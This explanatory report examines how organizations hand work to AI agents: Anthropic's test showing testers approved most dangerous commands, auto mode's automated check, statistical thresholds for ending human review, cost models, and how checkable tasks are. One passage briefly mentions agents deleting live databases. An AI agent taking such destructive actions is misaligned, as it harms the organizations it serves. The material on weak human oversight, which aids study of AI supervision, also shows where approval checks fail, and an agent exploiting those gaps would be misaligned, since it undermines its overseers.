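A 97% approval rate could mean that nearly all the commands were fine. To find out, Anthropic paid a research vendor to test 1,053 people as they worked on coding tasks in a test environment, without knowing what the study measured. Partway through, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. Testers also became less attentive as a session went on, with the refusal rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated check in Claude Code's auto mode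 blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers also had no code of their own to lose, so working developers may be more careful. But even if developers catch two or three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, most would still get through. This makes the logs less reassuring, since a human who approves everything by reflex still counts as a human in the loop.

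In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, while large enterprise customers still had to switch it on. In late October it announced that most of its other apps would follow on those plans. This form of supervision began with programmers and reached office work within three months. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

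Auto mode gave agents more freedom when users had previously approved each command, but it added a check for users who had turned off all prompts. Gusto, a payroll software company, adopted it because constant prompts were leading its engineers to bypass the checks entirely.

### The deployment overhang

Anthropic concludes from its logs that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise. Its main evidence is the length of the longest turns in Claude Code. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. It rose smoothly, whereas better models alone should have produced clearer jumps when they were released. Users were apparently learning to delegate work that existing models could already do.

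Inside Anthropic, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Anthropic also cites an estimate by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 would succeed 50% of the time on tasks that take a person nearly five hours.

METR's five-hour figure measures how long the task would take a human, while Anthropic's 45-minute figure measures how long the model ran, so the difference between them is not the size of the overhang. A model might finish a five-hour job in 20 minutes. Turn length also falls when models get faster or split work among several copies, even if users trust them more. The typical turn lasted about 45 seconds throughout, perhaps because most requests are small. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, as Claude Code's user base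 doubled and people returned from holidays to more ordinary work.

Whether an agent "can handle" a task also depends on how often it must succeed. A 50% success rate might be acceptable for a draft that a programmer will test anyway, but no shop would let an agent issue refunds if half of them were wrong. Some apparently unused capability is therefore a lack of reliability, the problem that builders in Pan and colleagues' study ranked first. A better measure would compare, task by task, what an agent can do reliably with what its owner permits. ExxonMobil's separate ratings for its drilling-data agent are a rare published example.

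### How much evidence it takes to let go

An organization may have a dependable agent without knowing that it is dependable. In *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, Cho and Sun (2026) work out how much evidence an organization needs before it can safely stop reviewing an AI system's answers.

In their model, one AI program answers a question and a second, the verifier, scores the answer between 0 and 1 and gives feedback. The first program revises its answer until the score reaches a chosen threshold or it runs out of attempts. Answers that pass go out with no human review, and the remaining tasks go to an expert. The organization wants to release as many answers as possible while keeping the share of wrong answers among them below a limit, such as 5%. Since the verifier can be wrong, experts first grade a sample of the answers that passed.

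The statistics resemble factory quality control. If the true error rate were 5%, the chance of grading 45 answers and finding no error would be 0.95^45, or just under 10%. An organization that sees 45 correct answers in a row can therefore be 90% confident that the error rate is below 5%. If it finds one error, it needs 77 graded answers in total for the same confidence. An organization that tests many thresholds at once needs stronger evidence for each, because one might pass by luck. Cho and Sun's method corrects for this.

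The number of gradings needed depends mainly on how far the true error rate *e* is below the tolerance *α*. It is proportional to 1/(*α* − *e*)², so halving the gap requires about four times as many. In simulations with a tolerance of 10%, a system with a 5% error rate needed 600 gradings to have a good chance of approval at the target level of automation, while one with a 9% error rate needed 16,300. Cho and Sun also prove that no other method can avoid this inverse-square growth. Running the AI more often does not help, because it shows only how many answers the verifier passes, not how many are right.

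They tried the method on 8,495 questions about companies' financial reports, with a tolerance of 5%. The table compares some possible rules for releasing an answer without review, tested on 1,000 questions set aside for the purpose.

| Rule for releasing an answer | Share of tasks released | Errors among released answers |
|---|---|---|
| Score of at least 0.90 three times in a row | 86.9% | 8.17% |
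| Score of at least 0.95 five times in a row | 76.9% | 5.72% |
| Perfect score three times in a row | 1.3% | 0% |
| One perfect score within ten attempts | 25.0% | 1.20% |

The last rule is the best of those that meet the tolerance, but an organization would not know the true error rates. With 1,000 expert gradings, the method approved that rule in 3 of 30 trials and sent every task to a human in the other 27. With 5,000 gradings, it approved the rule in 29 of 30. The AI system had not changed, but the additional gradings established that it was safe to use, so average automation rose from 2.5% to 24.17%.

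The result separates two reasons an organization might delegate little. Its system may not be good enough, in which case more testing will not help, or the system may be good enough but the organization lacks proof. On a harder set of questions, the perfect-score rule had an error rate of about 1.5%, well within the 5% tolerance, yet 800 gradings were never enough to approve it. An outside observer would see a deployment overhang, but the organization would still be right to hold back given the evidence it had.

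In a real organization, the guarantee holds only while the AI system stays the same and the tasks resemble those in the sample, so the organization must grade again after changing models. All errors also count equally, although sending a $60 refund to the wrong person matters less than sending a $60,000 one. The study tested question answering, not actions, and its grades came from a benchmark's answer key and corrected automated scoring. If working accountants had to make 5,000 separate judgments instead, at five minutes each, they would need more than 400 hours. Organizations can collect such evidence much sooner in domains where checking is quick than in those that depend on reviewers' limited time.

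### A retreat in August 2026?

Organizations can also reduce the freedom they give agents. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, describes a survey by the technology news site VentureBeat. In July 2026, 75% of respondents at organizations with autonomous agents either let some changes reach production systems based on automated tests alone or were preparing to within a year. In August, the figure was 56%. The share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

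The two samples are only loosely comparable. VentureBeat surveyed separate groups of self-selected readers and panel members, so it did not observe any company changing its mind. About 118 of August's 140 respondents were at organizations with autonomous agents. A 19-point drop between random samples of similar size would be too large to put down to chance, but this drop could reflect different kinds of people answering each month.

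One known difference between the samples cannot explain the drop. People with the final say on AI purchases made up 44% of the July sample and 53% of the August sample. In both months they were more willing than other respondents to do without human review, so having more of them should have raised the August figure. Within that group alone, the share willing to do without review fell from 88% to 61%.

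July may have been the unusual month. *Enterprise AI is entering an evaluation gap* puts the comparable share in June at 66% of 157 respondents, which makes the drop from June to August about 10 points. The drop would be larger if June's figure included respondents without autonomous agents, because the August share on that basis is 47%. VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations* reports that the share of organizations that fully trusted automated testing nearly tripled between June and July, which is hard to believe of companies in general. A modest retreat among VentureBeat's readers seems likely, but the evidence for one across the wider market is weak.

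The cause is also unclear. Widely reported cases of agents deleting live databases gave companies a reason for caution, as did their own experience. In August, 61% of respondents whose organizations test AI before release said that an agent or AI feature had passed those tests in the past year and then failed in front of customers.

Business leaders do not seem to expect the caution to last. In Deloitte's *AI Agents are Only the Beginning* (August 2026), 61% expected most of the agents they use to be generally autonomous within four years, with people overseeing them. Permissions are narrower for now. In VentureBeat's survey from the same month, 32% of organizations with autonomous agents already let changes go live without human review, but only for specific agents or changes they considered low-risk.

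## The cost calculation behind delegation

Even a reliable agent may not be worth using. A company has to pay to run it, pay someone to check its work and cover the cost of its mistakes, and the total can exceed the cost of having an employee do the work.

### What a delegated task costs

Let *A* be the cost of running the agent on one task and *V* the cost of verifying the result. The agent gets the task wrong with probability *e*. The check catches a share *q* of those errors, and each error caught costs *R* to repair. Each error missed causes a loss *L*. The expected cost of handing over the task, meaning the average over many similar tasks, is:

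*A* + *V* + *e*[*qR* + (1 − *q*)*L*]

An employee who does the task instead costs *W* in wages. Employees make mistakes too, so if a share *h* of their tasks contain an error that nobody catches, the full cost is *W* + *hL*. How easy the work is to check largely determines *V*, and how easy it is to undo determines *R* and *L*. The law and the company's contracts help determine who pays *L*.

The table applies the formula to three tasks. All the numbers are invented, and the wage costs leave out employees' errors for now.

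| | Fixing a bug | Paying a small refund | Making a large payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee's wage cost, *W* | $150 | $6 | $15 |
| Running the agent, *A* | $5 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Checking, *V* | $20 | None | $12 |
| Agent's error rate, *e* | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| Share of errors caught, *q* | 90% | None | 95% |
| Repair, *R* | $150 | Not applicable | $15 |
| Loss from a missed error, *L* | $500 | $40 | $50,000 |
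| **Expected cost with the agent** | **$62** | **$2.50** | **$37.64** |

The agent fails at one bug fix in five, yet using it costs less than half as much as paying a programmer. Running and checking it costs $25 per fix, and its errors add an average of 0.2 × (0.9 × $150 + 0.1 × $500), or $37, for a total of $62. At these costs, the company would still save a little money if the agent failed at two-thirds of the fixes.

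Nobody checks the refunds, so the shop loses the full $40 whenever the agent wrongly pays one. At an error rate of 5%, these losses add an average of $2 per refund, and the total is still well below the clerk's $6.

The payment agent is the most accurate of the three, but it costs more than twice as much as the employee. About $25 of its $37.64 cost comes from the one payment in 2,000 where the agent makes an error that the checker misses. On these figures, a company should leave large payments to its staff.

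### Why the payment result is fragile

That conclusion assumes that employees never send a large payment to the wrong account. Suppose they make this mistake undetected once in 2,000 payments. The expected loss is then $25 per payment, which raises the employee's cost from $15 to $40 and makes the agent slightly cheaper.

At that rate, the employee lets through as many errors as the agent and its checker do together, so the comparison depends on labour. Running and checking the agent costs a little less than having someone make the payment. The employee becomes cheaper only if their error rate falls below about 0.045%. Few companies could measure a rate that small with any confidence. A company would have to see about 4,600 payments in a row without an error to be 90% confident that the rate was below 0.05%, by the arithmetic that Cho and Sun's method builds on.

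An agent saves only $2.36 per large payment, or about 6%, compared with nearly 60% for the bug fix and the refund. That small saving may explain why companies care little about delegating these payments, but expected cost alone cannot explain why many insist on human approval.

One possible reason is that two processes with the same average loss can differ in how much they lose at once. An employee who mistypes an account number usually does it once. An agent that misreads a supplier's details might send 20 payments of $50,000 to the wrong account before anyone notices. If this happened a twentieth as often as the employee's error, the expected loss would be the same, but each incident would lose the company $1 million. A large bank could absorb that, but a small firm might not survive it. The person who approves the agent may also expect more blame for its errors than for a clerk's.

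### When a check pays for itself

The formula also gives a rule for deciding whether to check an agent's work. Without a check, errors cost *eL* on average. A check costs *V* and replaces the loss *L* with the smaller repair cost *R* in the cases it catches. It therefore pays for itself when:

*V* < *eq*(*L* − *R*)

A check on the bug fix is worth up to $63, so the $20 check is well worth its price. A check on the large payment is worth up to $475. For the refund, suppose a clerk would catch 90% of errors and spend $6 correcting each one. A check is then worth only $1.53, which is less than the clerk's time is likely to cost. The shop should therefore leave its refund agent unchecked, even though it makes five times as many errors as the payment agent.

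The same rule can set the limit above which an action needs approval. If each check costs $2 and the other refund figures stay the same, checking saves money only when the possible loss exceeds about $50. The shop would let the agent pay smaller refunds on its own and have a clerk approve the rest. This assumes that the agent is equally accurate on large and small refunds, which may not hold because dishonest customers would have an incentive to keep their claims below the limit.

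Checking can take a lot of time even when each check is quick. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report that by August, agents working interactively with staff logged six hours for every hour employees worked. Reading everything their agents produced would take even non-technical employees half their work week. In response, staff have built tools to monitor the agents, which lowers *V* but probably also lowers *q*, because nobody reads all the output. Anthropic uses agents far more than most companies do, so few others probably face this problem on the same scale yet.

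### When the employee decides

The calculation so far assumes that the company decides, but in practice an employee often chooses whether to use AI and how carefully to check it. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models that decision mathematically. In the model, the employee chooses how often to delegate a task and how much effort to put into checking the result. More effort catches more of the AI's errors, but each additional unit of effort costs more and catches fewer additional errors. An employee who catches an error redoes the task by hand, so *R* is the cost of doing the work without AI. *L* is the benefit the employee forgoes plus any penalty for failure.

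The two models match closely. If redoing a task always worked, the expected cost in Huang and colleagues' model would reduce to the formula above. Because redoing a task sometimes fails, catching an error is worth slightly less than in that formula.

The paper's first main result is that the employee should delegate either all tasks of a given kind or none, because if delegating one is worthwhile, so is delegating the next. The employee either works by hand, delegates without checking, or delegates and checks. In the basic model, a small change in the AI's accuracy or the employee's skill can cause an abrupt switch between these patterns, so a department could go from hardly using agents to using them for everything after only a modest improvement in the technology. The switch becomes gradual if the model includes a cost that rises as the employee delegates more.

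The second result is that an employee's sensible choice can harm the organization. In Huang and colleagues' illustrative example, the employee succeeds at 75% of tasks and the AI at 65%. The difference between success and failure is worth 14 points to the employee and 26 to the organization. The organization also gives the employee's effort only 30% of the weight that the employee does.

If an employee cannot spot the AI's errors and a task takes 2 points of effort, delegating it saves the employee those 2 points but loses them 1.4 in successes (10% of 14), for a net gain of 0.6. The organization loses 2.6 in successes and gains only 0.6 from the saved effort, so it is 2 points worse off.

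A more accurate AI can make this worse. Suppose a faster colleague needs only 1 point of effort per task, so delegating saves too little effort to be worthwhile. If the AI's success rate rises to 70%, the expected loss from delegating falls to 0.7, and the colleague starts to delegate as well. The organization ends up 1 point worse off than when the AI was less accurate. But employees who are good at finding errors become more valuable with AI. If the organization can observe checking, it can also reward it directly, which in the model makes employees check more often.

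Huang and colleagues show how to fit the model to data from a clinician who diagnosed 38 cases from chest X-rays, first alone and then with AI. AI cut the average time per case by about a third. The share of cases in which the clinician matched the experts on all 14 possible conditions fell from 44.7% to 39.5%, while the AI alone scored 36.8%. Fitting the model to these figures gives an estimate that the clinician caught only about 9% of the AI's errors. However, the drop in accuracy is only two cases, from 17 correct to 15, and could easily be chance. Huang and colleagues present the example as a demonstration of the method, not a test of the theory.

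The theory offers another explanation for the careless approvals in Anthropic's experiment with coding agents. The testers had none of their own code at stake, so their *L* was close to zero and they had little reason to check.

### Set-up costs and volume

An agent also costs money before it completes its first task, because someone has to connect it to the company's systems, write its instructions and test it. If this setup costs *F*, the number of tasks the agent must complete to recover the money is *F* divided by the saving per task.

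Suppose set-up costs $50,000 for each of the three invented tasks. The company saves $88 on each bug fix, so it recovers its money after 569 fixes. It saves $3.50 on each refund, so it needs about 14,300 refunds. It needs about 21,200 large payments, even counting the employee's errors. A shop that pays 20 refunds a day would break even in almost two years, and one that pays 500 a day within a month. This may be part of why large companies are scaling agents faster than small ones, although large companies also have more technical staff and bigger budgets.

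Even before AI agents, some tasks that could be automated were not worth automating. Svanberg and colleagues (2024) studied whether automating tasks with computer vision, software that interprets images, would be cost-effective where it was technically feasible.

Software engineering has an advantage in set-up costs. Coding agents such as Claude Code come ready-made and work with the files and test programs that developers already have. The vendor bears much of the development cost and spreads it across many customers. A refund agent must be connected to one shop's order records and given instructions based on its policy, so the shop bears more of the set-up cost.

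Coding agents can also make it cheaper to automate other work. Tinkoff and colleagues found that 32% of respondents' organizations, and 41% of technology companies, had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it themselves with coding agents. Some of the builders are not programmers. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 US companies that use Claude. Faisal's *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (2026) reports that, of the about 100 examples of AI-built software from these interviews that the researchers could classify, 80% automated work people had done by hand, such as updating spreadsheets or chasing documents, and 20% replaced existing software. If this pattern holds more widely, early delegation in software helps other departments delegate their own work.

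Organizations have to pay to maintain a tool as well as to build it. Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), a Chinese business site's account of the same interviews, describes an operations director at a large law firm who planned to build a recruitment dashboard with AI but gave up after working out the costs. Agents need maintenance even when a company doesn't change them. Pan and colleagues found that a new version of the underlying model can break an agent tuned to the old one, so some teams keep old models running alongside new ones.

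### Running costs

How much the price of running an agent matters depends mostly on whose work it replaces. The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed in 2025 generally called running costs negligible compared with the cost of experts such as doctors and senior engineers. They tested the most powerful models available and chose by performance. One exception was a team whose infrastructure maintenance agent handled so much work that a commercial model would have cost too much, so the team adapted a freely available model and ran it on the company's own hardware. Another team sent simple steps to a small model and used an expensive one only for difficult reasoning.

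The invented examples show why high-volume, low-wage work is more sensitive to the cost of running the agent. If that cost rose tenfold, the bug fix would cost $107, still well below the programmer's $150, but the refund would cost $7, more than the clerk's $6. High wages therefore favour early delegation in software, but they cannot be the whole explanation, because lawyers and doctors are expensive too, and organizations still leave most legal and medical decisions to people.

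Tinkoff and colleagues found that by mid-2026, one in five respondents' organizations had restricted their use of AI because of operating costs, including the cost of tokens, the small pieces of text by which AI companies usually charge. The share was highest in technology, at 25%. About one in ten respondents reported limits on chatbots for this reason, and similar shares reported limits on coding agents and on other agents.

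Cost limits are most common at the companies that gain the most from AI. McKinsey identified 92 respondents who credited AI with at least 5% of their organization's operating profit and called its value significant. Of these, 18% said costs had constrained their use of coding agents, compared with 6% of other respondents. Michael Chui, who co-wrote the report, explains that the price of each token has fallen but companies' use of tokens has grown faster. Companies seem to run into this limit after they have delegated a lot of work, so it affects how far they expand their use of agents more than which tasks they delegate first. Still, 60% of respondents expect their organization's investment in AI to rise over the next year.

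### What companies say they gain

Under the formula, companies delegate work to save money. Their stated reasons fit this only partly. Pan and colleagues asked builders of deployed agents about their reasons, and of the 66 who answered, 80% wanted higher productivity, 72% wanted to reduce the hours people spent on tasks, and only 12% mentioned reducing risk. Pan and colleagues suggest that companies favour productivity projects partly because they can measure success by comparing how long the work takes, whereas a reduction in risk takes much longer to show. Companies may therefore start with tasks whose savings are easy to demonstrate, even if other tasks would save more.

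Speed also matters, but the formula leaves it out. Some interviewed teams said agents taking several minutes were still ten times faster than people. Most of these agents worked in the background, on jobs that staff would otherwise have had to fit around their main duties.

Companies more often describe higher productivity as doing more work than as doing the same work for less. In the *Working with AI* interviews, according to Huxiu, 55% of the uses with a clear benefit raised the company's output and 19% cut its costs. Faisal adds that about half of the output gains came from speeding up or extending existing work, and the rest from improving products and services or creating new ones. These percentages do not describe businesses in general, because the researchers chose the companies for variety and all of them were Anthropic's customers.

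When work would otherwise go undone, the cost of using an agent should be compared with the value of the work, not with an employee's wage. For example, fixing a minor bug might be worth $100 to a company. The company wouldn't pay $150 for a programmer's time to fix it, but if using an agent lowers the cost to $62, the company gains $38, even though its spending goes up. In a 2025 survey, Anthropic's staff said that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have been done otherwise, including exploratory projects that would have cost too much by hand. A domain with a long backlog of small, useful jobs can therefore use many agents without replacing much human work. Software teams commonly have such backlogs, while a payments department can only pay the invoices the company receives.

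Saving employees' time also does not automatically save the employer money. Huxiu describes an executive who discovered that employees were hiding the ten hours a week AI saved them because they wanted to spend the time walking their dogs. Anthropic found few layoffs among the 58 companies but reduced hiring, which suggests that much of the wage savings comes from jobs left unfilled.

Agents are not most common in the functions where organizations most often report savings from AI. Tinkoff and colleagues asked respondents whose organizations used AI in a given function whether it had lowered that function's costs over the past year. Supply chain management came first, with 41% reporting a reduction, followed by service operations at 38% and manufacturing at 37%. IT was near the bottom at 28%, and knowledge management was last at 25%. Yet IT and knowledge management lead McKinsey's ranking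 for scaling agents, while supply chains and manufacturing are near the bottom. The cost figures cover all kinds of AI, and a factory may save money with older systems that predict when machines will fail. Even so, the two rankings should be more alike if companies first deployed agents where AI had most often cut costs.

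## Checking the work: why testable tasks go early

Cost savings only partly explain which tasks organizations hand over first. Ease of checking may explain more. An organization gains little from an agent if it cannot tell good work from bad, and checking can take anywhere from a second to several years.

### Three kinds of check

The easiest check is an automatic test, a program that compares the work with a stated requirement and reports whether it passes. It runs in seconds and takes almost no effort to repeat. A quick look by a competent person takes a few minutes of their attention each time. For some work neither is enough, and the only real check is the outcome, which comes months or years later and depends partly on luck.

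Some tasks are hard to do but easy to check, and others are easy to do but hard to check. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), by the AI researcher Jason Wei, gives the example of a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to build, but anyone can quickly see whether it works. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. Inventing a diet takes a minute, but finding out whether it makes people healthier takes years.

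### A code change, a hire and a strategy memo

Suppose the online shop asks a coding agent to change its refund software so that the 30-day limit starts on the delivery date instead of the order date. A compiler, the program that translates code into a form the computer can run, rejects the change within seconds if it breaks the rules of the programming language. But the compiler doesn't check whether the refunds are correct, so code that pays every customer twice can still compile.

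Tests then run the software on prepared cases. One submits a claim 29 days after delivery, which should be refunded, and another submits a claim after 31 days, which should be refused. If the agent has left the old rule in one part of the code, a test fails. The agent can read the error message, correct the code and rerun the test before anyone spends time on it. In *rethinking verifiability*, Kim considers it useful that agents can also write their own checks for parts of a problem as they work.

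Tests cover only the requirements that somebody thought to write down. Two people would probably not write the same tests for the same system, as Keles points out in a blog post on verification. Perhaps nobody wrote a test for a replacement kettle, where the 30 days could start from either the first delivery or the second. A programmer reviewing the change might spot this in ten minutes, partly because the compiler and the tests have already removed the cruder errors.

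Someone has to prepare such tests in advance, and Wei notes that this early work makes the later checks easy. Software companies had already done much of it for their human programmers, so many tests were in place before they began using agents.

Suppose an agent ranks 80 applicants for a manager's job and recommends one. A recruiter can confirm in minutes that she has the experience the agent lists. But it takes months to find out whether she was a good choice, and the employer never learns how the other 79 would have done. The employer would also need 45 good outcomes in a row to be 90% confident that fewer than 5% of recommendations are bad, by the arithmetic behind Cho and Sun's method. At 20 hires a year, that takes more than two years.

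A strategy memo is even harder to check. If an agent recommends that the shop expand into Canada, a colleague can check the sales figures in an afternoon. But if the shop follows the advice and loses money, the memo may have been wrong or a rival may have cut its prices. The shop makes the decision only once and cannot see what would have happened otherwise.

Organizations can still use AI heavily for work that is hard to check. Strategy was among the most common uses in the Census survey, and a memo has no effect until a manager acts on it. Difficulty checking work seems to limit AI's autonomy more than its use.

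### Training on tasks with checkable answers

Checking also matters long before an organization buys an agent, because it affects what AI companies can train models to do. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. This works best where a program can tell whether an answer is right.

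Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He lists five properties that help: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the score closely tracks real quality, and the score can rank attempts from better to worse. A bug fix with good tests has most of these properties, while a strategy memo arguably has none.

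Andrej Karpathy, another AI researcher, describes verifiable tasks as those an AI can "practice". He says a model must be able to start again after each attempt, make many attempts efficiently and receive a reward for good ones (quoted in Willison, 2025). Such repetition is possible in software, where a developer can reset a test copy of a program thousands of times a night, but not in hiring, where an employer cannot repeat the same hire to see how often it works out.

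Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks researchers have proposed, and that most of these were easy to verify. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, as he acknowledges, a benchmark that is hard to grade would struggle to become popular. The record therefore contains few hard-to-check tasks on which AI could have failed. The law also describes how easily developers can train a model, not whether companies will let it act alone.

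### Telling the two effects apart

Software work is easy to check on the job, and models can also train on checkable coding tasks, so we can't tell from software's early lead which advantage matters more. Some other tasks have only one of them. Kim distinguishes a coding task that comes with its own tests from a competition mathematics problem, which a trainer can grade only by holding the answer. A company that asks an agent about a financial report has no such answer to check against, even if the model practised on thousands of graded questions. Conversely, a clerk can see at a glance whether a reply to an upset customer strikes the right tone, but a program that grades replies in training may score tone badly.

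Better evidence would come from holding the model fixed and varying the checks. A company could write thorough tests for a random selection of its software projects and see whether its programmers then gave the same agent more freedom on those projects. If they did, even where the agent was no more accurate, the reason would be that its work was easier to check. To measure the effect of training, researchers could look at teams whose checks stayed the same and see how much more they delegated when a new model came out.

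Usage logs do not establish why testable tasks go early, because they record what agents did but not how accurate they were or how much effort it took to check their work. The longest turns in Claude Code grew smoothly and did not jump when new models appeared, which is weak evidence that training was not the only cause of the growth.

If testable tasks go early mainly because AI models can be trained on them, employers could start handing over a new kind of work as soon as AI companies find a way to grade practice attempts at it. If the main reason is that employers can check the results, a better model will not be enough to make them hand over hiring.

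The two effects also reinforce each other. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) observes that code reviews, editors' corrections and audit logs can all become training data. Domains where experts check a lot of AI work may therefore get better agents sooner, and the experts may be helping to train the agents that replace them.

### When agents are cheap and checks are not

Catalini and colleagues build an economic model around the difference between the cost of automating a task and the cost of verifying it. They expect the cost of automation to keep falling as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verification does not fall in the same way, because it depends on people's time and experience, and they expect it to rise if experienced checkers become scarcer. In their formula, it equals:

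*w* × *t* / *S*

Here *w* is the checker's wage, *t* is the delay before anyone can tell whether the work was right, and *S* is the checker's experience. The delay can be milliseconds for a compiler error and years for a venture capital investment. A longer delay raises the cost even if the review is short, because the checker is responsible for the work until the outcome is known.

Experienced checkers judge work faster, but they also earn more, so each check can cost more. For example, if wages rise with experience to the power of 1.5, someone with four times the experience earns eight times as much. If they check work four times as fast, each check costs twice as much.

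In the model, an agent is worth using when it costs less than an employee's wage, and a check is affordable when it costs less than a set verification budget. Catalini and colleagues combine these conditions to define four zones by cost. The example tasks below only illustrate the zones.

| Zone | Cost to automate | Cost to verify | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe industrial | Low | Affordable | Fixing a bug that existing tests cover |
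| Runaway risk | Low | Too high | Ranking job applicants |
| Human artisan | High | Affordable | Repairing a leaking pipe |
| Pure tacit | High | Too high | Preparing a deputy to run the company |

Suppose a company has 100 tasks. Agents are cheap for 60 of them, checks are affordable for 50, and 35 meet both conditions. Those 35 are in the safe zone, and the 25 that agents can do cheaply but the company can't afford to check are in the runaway risk zone. If agents become cheap for all 100 tasks while the cost of checking stays the same, the safe zone grows from 35 tasks to 50 and the risk zone from 25 to 50. Better agents alone can therefore increase the number of tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to check.

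Catalini and colleagues predict that firms will deploy agents in the risk zone anyway, because they save the full cost of checking but bear only part of the damage. Suppose a $12 check would prevent an average of $30 in harm, two-thirds of it to outsiders. The check would spare the firm only $10 in harm, so the firm would skip it, even though society would be better off with it.

The evidence so far only partly supports this model. It fits the early popularity of chatbots, image generators and short pieces of code, whose output people can judge in seconds. Some users do skip checks, for example by running Claude Code with every permission prompt switched off. But most executives in the PYMNTS survey limited agents to looking things up, and employers still mostly leave hiring decisions to people. Employees seem more willing to use unchecked work than their companies are to authorize it.

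The prediction rests partly on two assumptions that Catalini and colleagues present as simplifications. The core version of the model counts an agent as deployed wherever it costs less than an employee, without subtracting the firm's losses from the agent's errors. It also applies the same verification budget to every task, although a company would sensibly pay far more to check a $50,000 payment than a $40 refund. Catalini and colleagues expect stricter liability to raise that budget. A firm that bears most of the damage from errors has good reason to keep unverifiable tasks away from agents.

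The delay before an error is discovered can also vary within a single task. A compiler finds a misplaced bracket immediately, but a security flaw in the same code may stay hidden for years. Software is therefore in the safe zone for some errors and the risk zone for others.

Another assumption in the model is that checking requires scarce experts. The evidence for this is mixed. In a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic found that people with more subject expertise succeeded more often, but that experts did only modestly better than intermediate users. This suggests that many people can supervise coding agents well enough, although finishing a session successfully is different from catching a subtle error. Expertise may matter more for research overviews. Anthropic's Peter McCrory says in Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) that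 Claude can produce one in minutes, but that its value depends on the user's ability to evaluate it.

A human strategist's memo is as hard to verify as an agent's, so the difficulty of checking can't by itself explain why companies keep such work with people. Companies would also need some other reason to trust people. They may know an employee's track record, and they can question her about her reasons or dismiss her.

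### A limit on autonomy in finance

Banks often have to show how they reached a decision, whether or not it was right. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (Han, 2026) argues that this requirement limits how much autonomy banks can defensibly give an agent. An agent that only summarizes a loan application leaves a person to make and defend the decision. If the agent refuses the loan, the bank may have to explain that refusal to an examiner months later.

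Han calls the difference between the evidence a bank needs and the evidence it has kept the "verifiability gap". The bank can close this gap by requiring human approval, recording what the agent did at each step, or preserving the exact model and data so that it can rerun the decision. Han predicts that as agents become more capable, their autonomy will level off at an "authority ceiling", the point where the bank can no longer produce the evidence it needs. Autonomy will level off sooner, Han predicts, for decisions with higher stakes.

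Han's experiments show how the evidence can disappear. In one, four versions of Claude Opus released over 185 days received the same 32 invented financial cases and the same instructions. The second version's usual decisions matched the first's in every case, but agreement then fell to 29 of 32. Every changed decision was more cautious, such as holding a share instead of buying it. The new decisions may have been better, but a bank with access only to the newer model could not have reproduced the old ones.

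The arrangement of agents also mattered. With a small model on fixed settings, a single agent and a group of ten each repeated their decisions every time, but they agreed with each other in only 16 of the 32 cases. In a test with variable settings, a group of forty escalated all eight money-laundering alerts, although smaller arrangements had cleared some of them. Escalating every alert is easy to reproduce, but it is useless for deciding which alerts deserve attention.

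These results show that replaying a decision can fail, but not whether banks limit agents' autonomy for this reason, so the authority ceiling remains a prediction. A bank also cannot rerun a human underwriter's thoughts from six months ago, but examiners have accepted the underwriter's account of the decision. If they came to accept an agent's detailed records in the same way, the ceiling would rise without any change in the technology.

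### More output than anyone can read

Even when a competent person can check each piece of work quickly, checking becomes a burden if agents produce enough of it. In Anthropic's study of its own staff, Wilmers and colleagues identify human attention as the bottleneck. Reading all their agents' output would take non-technical employees about half their work week on average, though this varies widely between departments.

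*Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) estimates that reading a week of agent output would take 12 hours per person in marketing and communications, 26 in legal and policy, and 43 in finance and accounting. In engineering and research, it would take 424 hours, more than the 168 hours in a week. The estimates assume a reading speed of 250 words a minute and 0.75 words per token, so 424 hours of reading equals more than six million words per person.

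Nobody needs to read everything agents produce, since a lot of it is intermediate material. But checking a contract takes longer than reading it. The estimates are therefore a rough guide to volume and do not measure how much checking the work requires.

Organizations delegate software work the most, even though engineers would need by far the longest to read their agents' output. If people had to read everything before they could trust it, software should have been delegated late. Automatic tests may explain why it wasn't, since they let engineers accept code they have only partly read. Anthropic's engineers may also tolerate more unread work than other companies would.

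Their code does not seem to have become obviously worse. According to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, the company deleted or reversed agent-written code about as often as human-written code. However, employees chose when to adopt agents, so this was not a controlled experiment, and the comparison misses any mistakes that engineers did not notice.

Supervision already takes up a good deal of the work. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in sessions waiting for a person's input. They must have spent some of that time waiting for new instructions, and an idle agent does little harm. The share of interactive sessions that employees devoted to managing agents is a clearer sign of the burden, and it rose from 10% to 22%. One engineer also complained that agents raise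 trivial problems as urgently as serious ones.

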